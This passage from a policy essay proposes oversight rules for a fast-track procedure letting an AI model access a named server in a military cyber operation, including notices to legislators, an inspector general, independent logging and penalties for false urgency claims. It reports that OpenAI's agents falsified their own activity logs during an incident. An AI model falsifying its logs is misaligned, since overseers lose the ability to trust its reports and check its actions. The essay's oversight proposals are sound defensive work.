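The body should therefore send the committees its own notice, so that legislators can compare the two accounts. It should also tell its inspector general and an on-call judge before the model accesses the server. Six hours is enough time to do this. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an American system for urgent intelligence warnings that, in its first year, cut the time they took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. Within a month, the public could learn that the body had approved one military cyber request and whether anyone had objected.

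Reviewers would need the original request, the votes, the instructions to the model and a full log of what it did. A separate system should write the log, because OpenAI's agents falsified their own activity logs during the incident that reached Hugging Face, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. The inspector general could then check whether the model entered only the named server, whether anyone kept access after the deadline, and whether the threat to the hospitals was real. The defense committees could question the secretary in a closed hearing. The U.S. Code already entitles them to a quarterly briefing on military cyber operations, including clandestine ones.

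A review can't undo a bad operation, so the law should penalize false claims of urgency. For example, the department could lose access to the fast procedure for a year and need the full board's approval for every request.
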